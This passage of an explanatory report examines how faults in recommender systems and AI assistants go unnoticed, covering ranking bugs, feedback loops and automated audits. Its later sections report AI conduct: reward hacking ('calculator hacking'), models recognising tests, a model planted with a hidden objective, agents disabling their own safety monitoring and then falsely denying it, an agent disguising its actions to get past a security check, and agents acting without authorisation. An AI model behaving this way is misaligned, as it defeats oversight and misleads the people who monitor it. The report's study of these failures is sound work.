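How long the failure went unnoticed depends on when it began. According to the internal documents, the bug had no noticeable impact before October 2021. That could mean it was harmless until then, in which case engineers noticed the failure quickly and Facebook's tolerance for ranking errors hid nothing. It could also mean the bug had been letting a few extra posts through since 2019, in which case the failure went unnoticed for around two years or more.

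Finding the cause took months, perhaps because intermittent faults are hard to trace. The incident became public because someone gave the report to a journalist. Meta then confirmed it, and spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, along with small, temporary increases in internal metrics.

Osborne also said that the bug "has not had any meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". In a longer statement to Protocol, quoted in *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta argued that the failure affected very few views because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that fact-checking labels and removals had continued to work. The internal report sounds far more serious, estimating that up to half of News Feed views were exposed to potential "integrity risks". Both accounts could be accurate if the faulty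 code handled half of all views but few of those views were of posts it should have demoted.

Meta published nothing that would settle the question. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that Osborne gave no data to support his claim. Protocol pointed out that outsiders couldn't easily check it either, because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, to new users. Meta's quarterly reports might show an increase in violent content on Facebook, but the war in Ukraine could equally explain it.

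Even if Osborne was right, stable long-term metrics are weak evidence that little went wrong. A surge lasting a few weeks would hardly change a quarterly average, as with the bug behind Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025, but it would show clearly in a weekly count of views of repeat offenders' posts. Facebook's engineers evidently had some measure narrow enough to show the surge.

Some metrics might even have improved. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Demotion exists partly to counteract this. When demotion fails, clicks and comments may rise, so a team that watches only engagement could mistake the failure for an improvement.

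### Instagram's violent videos

Users noticed a different Meta failure immediately. On February 26, 2025, people around the world opened Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, and found video after video of real violence and death. Duffy dates the reports to the day before in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. Some affected users had turned on a setting meant to filter out such videos, according to The Korea Times (2025).

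Meta apologized on February 27 and said it had fixed the error, which had therefore gone undetected for a day or two at most. CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* reports that the company gave no details about the cause.

The difference in speed probably comes from how obvious each failure was to individual users and has little to do with how many people it reached, which Meta didn't disclose in either case. Someone who sees a killing between two cooking videos knows immediately that something is wrong, while a Facebook user who sees 13 misleading posts in a month instead of ten has no reason to suspect a bug.

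Users' complaints ended the sudden surge of violent videos, but they had less effect on the smaller number that Instagram recommended steadily. A longer investigation by CBS News found more than 600 Instagram accounts that posted real violence between February and April 2025. Users told its reporters that Instagram had recommended such videos to them before and after February 26. Instagram's "suggested for you" feature also promoted more than 300 accounts whose posts the platform had already flagged as sensitive, although Meta says its policy is not to recommend violent content.

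The error's effects may also have outlasted the repair, because correcting the ranking wouldn't have removed followers that accounts had already gained. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers that day.

### When the target metric counts a failure as success

Furman said that Instagram promoted his videos because they hold people's attention so well. If so, the recommender was meeting its target, and the problem was the target itself. In a milder example from the section *Human Analysis of the System* in Zinkevich's guide, someone searches an app store for "free games", gets a joke app and installs it. If engineers have trained the system to maximize installs, the install counts as a correct result, so giving the system a way to recognize joke apps won't help.

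X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain that it scores each post with a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability that the user will react in a certain way, and each w is the weight X gives to that reaction. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A 1% chance of a reply therefore earned a post as many points (0.135) as a 27% chance of a like. X has since cut the weight of a reply to 5.

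Li and Gao argue that letting one reaction substitute for another favors unreliable sources, whose posts attract many quick reactions and fewer written ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility ones. In their simulation, changing the weights barely reduced this advantage and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts unlikely to get replies or quotes reduced it much more. But Li and Gao count every reply as thoughtful, though some aren't, and nobody has tested the rule on real X users.

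The best evidence that engagement and preference can diverge is an audit of Twitter by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

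Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more hostility toward the other political side than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the ranked ones also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see the tweets, readers slightly preferred the ranked ones overall (by 0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18).

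In Twitter's internal experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the change looked like a success by its usage figures. Even a survey about the whole feed would not have revealed that people disliked the political part, because they slightly preferred the ranked feed overall.

Letting people choose wouldn't be a complete solution. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by how much each user said they valued them. This reduced hostility, but almost entirely by removing tweets from the other political side, and tweets attacking that side stayed about as common as before. The audit covered only one period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

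### Newer audits and what their averages hide

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar pattern with artificial users. In November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 invented people. Every account browsed both the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The table compares how common each kind of post was in the two feeds.

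| Kind of post | Change in the algorithmic feed, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39% | +80% | −4% (could be chance) |
| Polarizing | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Right-leaning | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | −6% (could be chance) | −1% (could be chance) | −17% |

The 39% average for toxic posts describes neither group. It is also a relative change from a low base, since only 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed were toxic. When the researchers changed the age, gender or location on an account's profile, they found almost no effect on average, because the effects went in different directions for different invented people. An operator who looked only at the average would conclude that the system mostly ignored these attributes.

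The two feeds in these comparisons also draw on different posts, since the algorithmic one includes accounts the user doesn't follow. Researchers had more control in an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, because they could build the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The engagement-based feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and almost 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed.

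The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, so an operator with a different audience might get a different result.

These audits show that an operator can know about a problem in general while its main metric continues to reward it. Zuckerberg described a very similar pattern in 2018, so the audits don't show that platforms had failed to notice it. When the metric rewards the problem, someone has to measure the harm separately, and in these cases outside researchers did.

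### How a recommender learns from clicks it caused

A recommender trains on people's clicks, but people can click only on what it shows them, so a mistake can become permanent. Suppose 10% of people who see video A click on it, compared with 12% for video B. B is better, but the recommender hasn't learned that yet.

1. The recommender shows each video to 100 people. By chance, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8. With samples this small, A would come out ahead in about 29% of cases.
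2. It trains on these clicks and estimates a click rate of 12% for A and 8% for B.
3. It shows A, which has the higher estimate, to the next 1,000 people.
4. It trains again on all the clicks so far, and repeats the process.

| Round | Views of A | Clicks on A | Views of B | Clicks on B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 100 | 8 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.2% | 8% |
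| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.1% | 8% |

The estimate for A settles near its true value of 10%. The estimate for B stays at 8% because nobody sees B again. The overall click rate is 10% in every round, so the operator's dashboard shows a stable system, although the system loses 20 clicks per 1,000 views. Reading more of the logs wouldn't reveal the loss, because they contain no further information about B.

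The remedy is to show some items at random. If the system picks between the two videos at random for 50 of every 1,000 people, about 25 of them see B in each round. On average, B's estimate overtakes A's after five rounds.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, ran into this problem. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) explains that the company trained its first ranking model on logs from a simpler system. In the following months, its new data covered only images that the existing model had ranked highly, and engineers noticed that this harmed later models. They then began showing randomly chosen results for a small percentage of requests. Models trained on this much smaller dataset performed better than models trained on the biased data. This is strong evidence that the feedback loop is real and that an operator can notice and break it. Companies that train language models on users' ratings face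 a related problem, since users can rate only the answers they receive.

### What repeated retraining does in simulations

With many users, the loop can make people's behavior more alike. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item, based partly on taste and partly on the recommender's ranking. The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, a random one, and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes.

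They paired each user with the person whom the recommender considered most similar and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed:

J = (items that both consumed) / (items that either consumed)

If two users had each consumed ten items, five of them the same, their Jaccard index (J) would be 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender produced.

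Recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar for a while, but the users then recovered. When retrained at every step, all the recommenders except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This effect grew with each cycle, but users didn't get more value from what they consumed. Those who got the least value tended to have converged the most, so an average would understate the harm to people with unusual tastes.

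Other simulations had similar results. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a toy movie recommender that learned from its own recommendations wrongly estimated that two users had the same preferences. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) describes a simulated recommender of scientific papers that suggested fewer papers from other fields each time the researchers retrained it on readers' responses. The decline stopped when the researchers corrected for how likely readers had been to see each paper. In preliminary tests, Chaney and colleagues also found that reweighting the data could make users less alike and increase the value they got.

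### Could a recommender gain by changing its users?

In Chaney's simulation, people's tastes never change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider what happens if tastes can change. If a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can score better by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. For instance, it could narrow their interests or drive away the people whose clicks it can't predict.

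A system with an incentive like this won't necessarily act on it. Ordinary training corrects each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward a choice that makes later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still holds when the training method changes.

In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in the next round, so a program could accept a worse score now in return for a better one later. Programs with ordinary training almost never did this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make this trade, although the scoring rule had not changed.

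They also simulated a news site where users became more interested in the topics of articles they saw and visited less if they disliked their recommendations. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The additional change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that better systems could be more prone to it.

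The results show that one training method can lead a recommender to exploit an opportunity that another method does not. They don't show that real users would respond in the same way, because the researchers built these reactions into the simulation. Companies may do something similar by hand, since they run competing versions of a recommender and keep those that retain the most users. If one version retains people by changing them, the company could select it without knowing why it retained more users.

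A recommender that drove away hard-to-predict users would be failing strategically, because it would harm particular people to improve its score. This failure would also be hard to detect, since those users would disappear from the data and the remaining ones would look well served. The proposed remedy was to move each program between copies of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

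### Do real users change?

The field evidence is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence of a lasting effect. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

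The accounts people followed may explain this. People who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds came to contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Once people follow an account, they keep seeing its posts even without the algorithm, and the recommender can use the follow as evidence of their own taste.

This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found that switching off the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes. By then, users might already have followed the accounts it had recommended. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The experiment also found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

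Other results count against a strong loop. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube or Google's search engine. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit in which automated Twitter accounts built networks with or without the site's follow suggestions. Accounts that ignored the suggestions ended up with more homogeneous networks, the opposite of what Chaney's simulation would suggest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) notes that results in large field experiments depend heavily on how the particular recommender works.

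In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-based feed changed what people saw and made them perceive more hostility between the parties. But it didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared over the eight weeks. So a recommender that learns from likes and shares would have received much the same signals from them as before.

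## Can automated audits find what people miss, including deliberate misbehavior?

Outside researchers had to recruit volunteers or run artificial accounts to find out what X's algorithm was showing people. The developer of a chat assistant already has the transcripts and can use another language model to read far more of them than its staff could. People seem to miss rare faults largely because their minds wander, and software doesn't have that problem. But language models share many blind spots, and a model that recognizes an audit may behave better during it.

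### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses deployment simulation to estimate how the model will behave. Williams and colleagues describe five steps in this method.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply.
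3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. Automated graders look for the kinds it does track. Each grader is GPT-5 with fixed instructions, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Most safety tests have nothing like the fifth step, which can prove a forecast wrong.

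The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A fault that occurred mainly when people uploaded contracts would therefore not have shown up.

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before. Both can predict whether a kind of forbidden content, such as hate or harassment, will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). The advantage disappeared for smaller changes, where the simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the usual tests in nine.

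Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at how it was behaving.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
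|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive, since lying about tools more than tripled and the forecast was off by only 4%. Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer most needs to know about those categories but can't tell in advance which they will be.

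### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table concerns a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model could score higher by appearing to do research. OpenAI classifies the behavior as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward signal.

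This was the most common misaligned behavior in any of the deployments studied, but a user would have had little reason to complain, because the sum could well be right and the reply looked researched. Williams and colleagues don't say when OpenAI first noticed it, so we don't know how long it went undetected.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with the misbehavior. The researchers later simulated that release, already knowing about the behavior, and concluded that their auditor would have found it beforehand. They call this limited evidence because it rests on a single, fairly common behavior. OpenAI makes a stronger claim in a heading of its summary, where it writes that automated auditing "found" the new misbehavior.

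Calculator hacking also persisted after it was discovered. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, which would have led a developer who relied on it to think the problem had almost disappeared. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched those in real use, but for some categories they were far off. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

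Tools such as browsers are hard to simulate because their results depend on the outside world. For coding agents, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff. Another model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator more information, such as the code as it stood at the time, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

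### How rare a failure can an audit find?

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers ran their auditor on about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They conclude that any new kind occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. A behavior that common should appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten unknown kinds of misbehavior this common, the chance of missing at least one because it appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

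The calculation assumes that the auditor will identify any new misbehavior that appears at least ten times. This is a strong assumption, and the main evidence for it is calculator hacking. The retailer's date fault shows how it could fail. At 0.2% of conversations, the fault would appear about 1,400 times in a sample of that size, but a grader without the order records could miss every one.

Simulation before release can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Developers can improve the odds by replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, but they still need separate tests that try to provoke rare failures.

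This limit matters little for an error-tolerant deployment, as long as the errors really do little harm. If a support assistant gives one customer in ten million the wrong delivery date, nobody needs to find out. The limit matters much more once the assistant can reset passwords.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results still identified the better-behaved of two models more often than chance. A retailer with its own records could do better than an outsider by replaying last month's conversations before accepting an update to its assistant.

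### Anthropic's degraded answers

Sometimes users notice a fault that automated tests miss. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline looked like normal variation at first but came from three separate bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

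Anthropic's evaluations were noisy and, the company wrote, "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result counts a recovery as a success, even though the user may have seen the mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

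Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that engineers had identified the causes by September 12, five or six weeks after quality began to fall. Customers evidently complained about the errors rather than tolerating them, but the company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the ones any popular product receives.

InfoQ (2026) describes a similar problem from April 2026. Anthropic told its coding assistant to keep its messages short after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later investigated complaints with broader tests and found a 3% drop, which would be easy to miss in a test of a few hundred questions. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, four days after introducing it.

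The investigation also produced some evidence that automated checks improve with better models. Anthropic ran its code-review tool on the software changes behind the complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 found one of the bugs when it could see enough of the surrounding code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. As with calculator hacking, however, the engineers already knew there was a bug to find.

### Deciding where to look

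An operator can combine users' reactions with automated reading of conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress while the user waited for hours.

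The judges also found faults that users apparently hadn't noticed, and newer judges did better than older ones. But the search starts from conversations that went badly for the user, so it would probably miss the customer who believes the 30-day answer and leaves satisfied. It might well have missed much of the calculator hacking too. A random sample, like the one used for deployment simulation, includes satisfied users in proportion to their numbers.

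It is hard to measure how much an automated monitor misses. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This doesn't show that it catches nearly all incidents, because employees report the ones they notice rather than a random sample, and those are probably also the easiest for the monitor to detect.

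About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehavior such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

An audit can also fail because it doesn't cover the right records. Anthropic's automated search of its transcripts for cybersecurity incidents missed a set of tests in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August 2026 while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts.

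### What it means that models recognize tests

The audits so far have concerned faults that occur whether or not anyone is looking. A strategic failure might depend on whether the model thinks it is being watched, so it matters whether a model can recognize a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 usually can when asked to classify transcripts of its own work. They also checked how often the model had raised the possibility of a test in its written reasoning while doing the work.

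| Source of transcripts | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoned that it was being tested | Reasoned about how its work would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29% |

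The first column shows how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real conversations when asked. It doesn't show that the model usually considers the question unprompted, and in most tests it rarely or never wrote that it was being tested. Its judgments seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with homework.

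The figures also don't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that in other experiments, covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that awareness of testing had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. So a low rate of misbehavior in a recognizable test is weak evidence of a low rate in real use.

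The website *Deployment Awareness* argues that the danger is smaller than it looks if a model recognizes most tests but not all of them. A model that misbehaved whenever it believed it was in real use would still be caught in the tests it failed to recognize. The strength of this argument depends on how many tests the model fails to recognize. GPT-5.2 mislabeled about four of the 360 transcripts from one private question set, but only about one of the 10,000 from tests for scheming, where such errors would matter most.

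The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three remedies: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested. Replaying real conversations is an example of the first. GPT-5.2 labeled replayed conversations as tests slightly less often than real ones, so a model that misbehaves only in real use should misbehave in the replay too. Reviewing a random sample of finished conversations, as the retailer does, also avoids the problem of models recognizing tests.

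*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* is an example of direct suppression. The researchers trained a model to add one kind of optional label to its code only during tests. When they then altered the model's internal activity as it ran, it acted during a test as if it were in real use. Nobody knows whether this would work as well on a model whose habits developed by accident.

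Recognizing deliberate misbehavior is a further difficulty, even if the model never suspects an audit. Many of OpenAI's graders read the model's written reasoning, for instance to check whether it stated something it had just described as untrue. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Training can cause this by accident if the reward depends on what the reasoning says, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. The criticism in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is about exactly this. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

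### Finding an objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a hidden goal to test whether auditors could uncover it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

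The model also exploited the other five errors, although nobody had rewarded it for that. It then exploited new ones that it read about in news articles during a conversation. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

In 2025, four teams who knew none of this investigated the model.

| Team | What it could use | Hours of work until the main discovery | Found the objective? |
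|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's internals and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | The model's internals and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 70, without success | No |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in one of the datasets. Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Team 3 wrote the beginnings of the model's replies, which got it to mention reward models. The team was about to search the data for the same words when another clue led it to the documents. Team 4 noticed plenty of odd behavior but couldn't work out what caused it. It had no data to check, so it couldn't rule out that the model had been trained to do each odd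 thing separately.

The result shows that people with good access can find a hidden objective. This one was unusually easy to find in one respect, because the training data described the errors in plain words. A goal that a model picked up from ordinary feedback would leave no such documents. But the researchers had also trained the model to conceal the objective, which made it harder to find. The hours the teams spent are a poor guide to which technique works best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

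Many operators of error-tolerant deployments rent a model over the internet and, like Team 4, see only its replies. The retailer that trained its assistant to reduce refund costs and complaints has better evidence. Its training data contains no instruction to refuse people who write in halting English, but an auditor could predict from the scoring formula that the assistant might do so.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

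The most direct evidence about deliberate misbehavior comes from OpenAI's reports on agents that acted without permission. The company began publishing them under a new framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It had promised the framework after outside researchers found that its agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public.

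By October 16, OpenAI had described 19 incidents. Most happened in May or June and came to light months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI disclosed four of them that week, all from June, and had not known about three of these until August or September. One involved an unauthorized payment on June 26 that OpenAI discovered in September, more than two months later.

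These agents were mostly working on tests and research tasks inside OpenAI, where a wrong answer does little harm and software does most of the checking. In one case, an agent took data from a government website without authorization, and the automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. In another, an agent working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found.

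OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. Two later incidents became known faster. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI dated one case to October 3, discovered the other on October 6, and had published both by October 20.

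More monitoring may well have shortened the lag between incidents and their discovery, but recent incidents always appear to have short lags because those with longer lags haven't been discovered yet. For example, nobody can yet count an October incident that OpenAI won't discover until January.

### Has a model exploited lax checking on purpose?

The closest public case comes from OpenAI's internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an automated security check blocked the model, which then disguised what it was doing to get past the check. This counts as a strategic failure because the behavior depended on what the check could detect and helped the model complete its task. However, the model openly stated the purpose of the disguise in both its reasoning and its comments to the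 user. OpenAI noticed the behavior because it was monitoring a small group of users, and it paused access to the model.

The two agents that weakened their monitoring are harder to classify. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted their instructions as permission to weaken them. ABC News reports that OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" yet. The false denial is more worrying than the misreading, although a model can also deny something because it has lost track of what it did.

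None of these cases shows a model misbehaving because it had worked out that its operator reads few outputs or expects a certain number of errors. No public case shows this in customer support or content moderation either. The known examples of models singling out vulnerable users come from experiments. This is only modestly reassuring, because such a model would be unusually hard to catch. But the agents in OpenAI's reports often wrote down their doubts and plans, which a model trying to stay hidden would be unlikely to do.

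A model can also benefit from lax checking without understanding that it is lax. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that automated graders may have rewarded cheating in earlier training. As Forlini quotes him, "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat the next time.

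## Has user feedback carried unnoticed faults into training?

Like the graders Bengio describes, users can reward answers without seeing everything that is wrong with them. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a confident wrong answer and the developer trains on that rating, the next model becomes slightly more likely to give the same answer. It is hard to show that this has happened in a real product. The best public evidence comes from two episodes at OpenAI, one involving flattery and the other involving goblins.

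### Four routes into training

A fault can pass from a deployed model to a later one in at least four ways. The table illustrates each one with the retailer's outdated return period for shoes.

| What the developer reuses | What happened in the deployment | What the next model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ratings | A customer gives "you have 30 days" a thumbs-up because it is clear and polite | Answers like this one score highly |
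| Silence or continued use | A customer reads the answer, closes the chat and doesn't come back | The answer solved the problem |
| Past decisions | A human agent with the same old help page rejects a return on day 45 | Day 45 is too late |
| Model outputs | The developer picks the assistant's fluent reply as a training example | To write similar replies |

Users rarely give explicit ratings, so developers also infer approval or disapproval from what users do next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether people accept or reject its suggestions.

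A rule that turns inaction into a rating can introduce its own errors. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with an open-source coding assistant. A suggestion counted as accepted if the programmer pressed the Tab key, and as rejected if ten seconds passed or the programmer typed something else. A programmer who stopped to answer the phone could therefore reject a good suggestion without meaning to. Errors from such interruptions are random and should mostly average out. But some long suggestions take more than ten seconds to read, so training on these ratings could make a model keep its suggestions short even when a longer one would be better.

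To train its Composer model, Cursor looks at what happens to the code after the model suggests an edit. Jackson and colleagues report that training on users' responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and made dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. Both changes suggest that the code got better, but a programmer also keeps an edit without complaint if it contains a bug that nobody has found. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour, while a bug may take weeks to cause trouble.

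### When only some decisions produce a label

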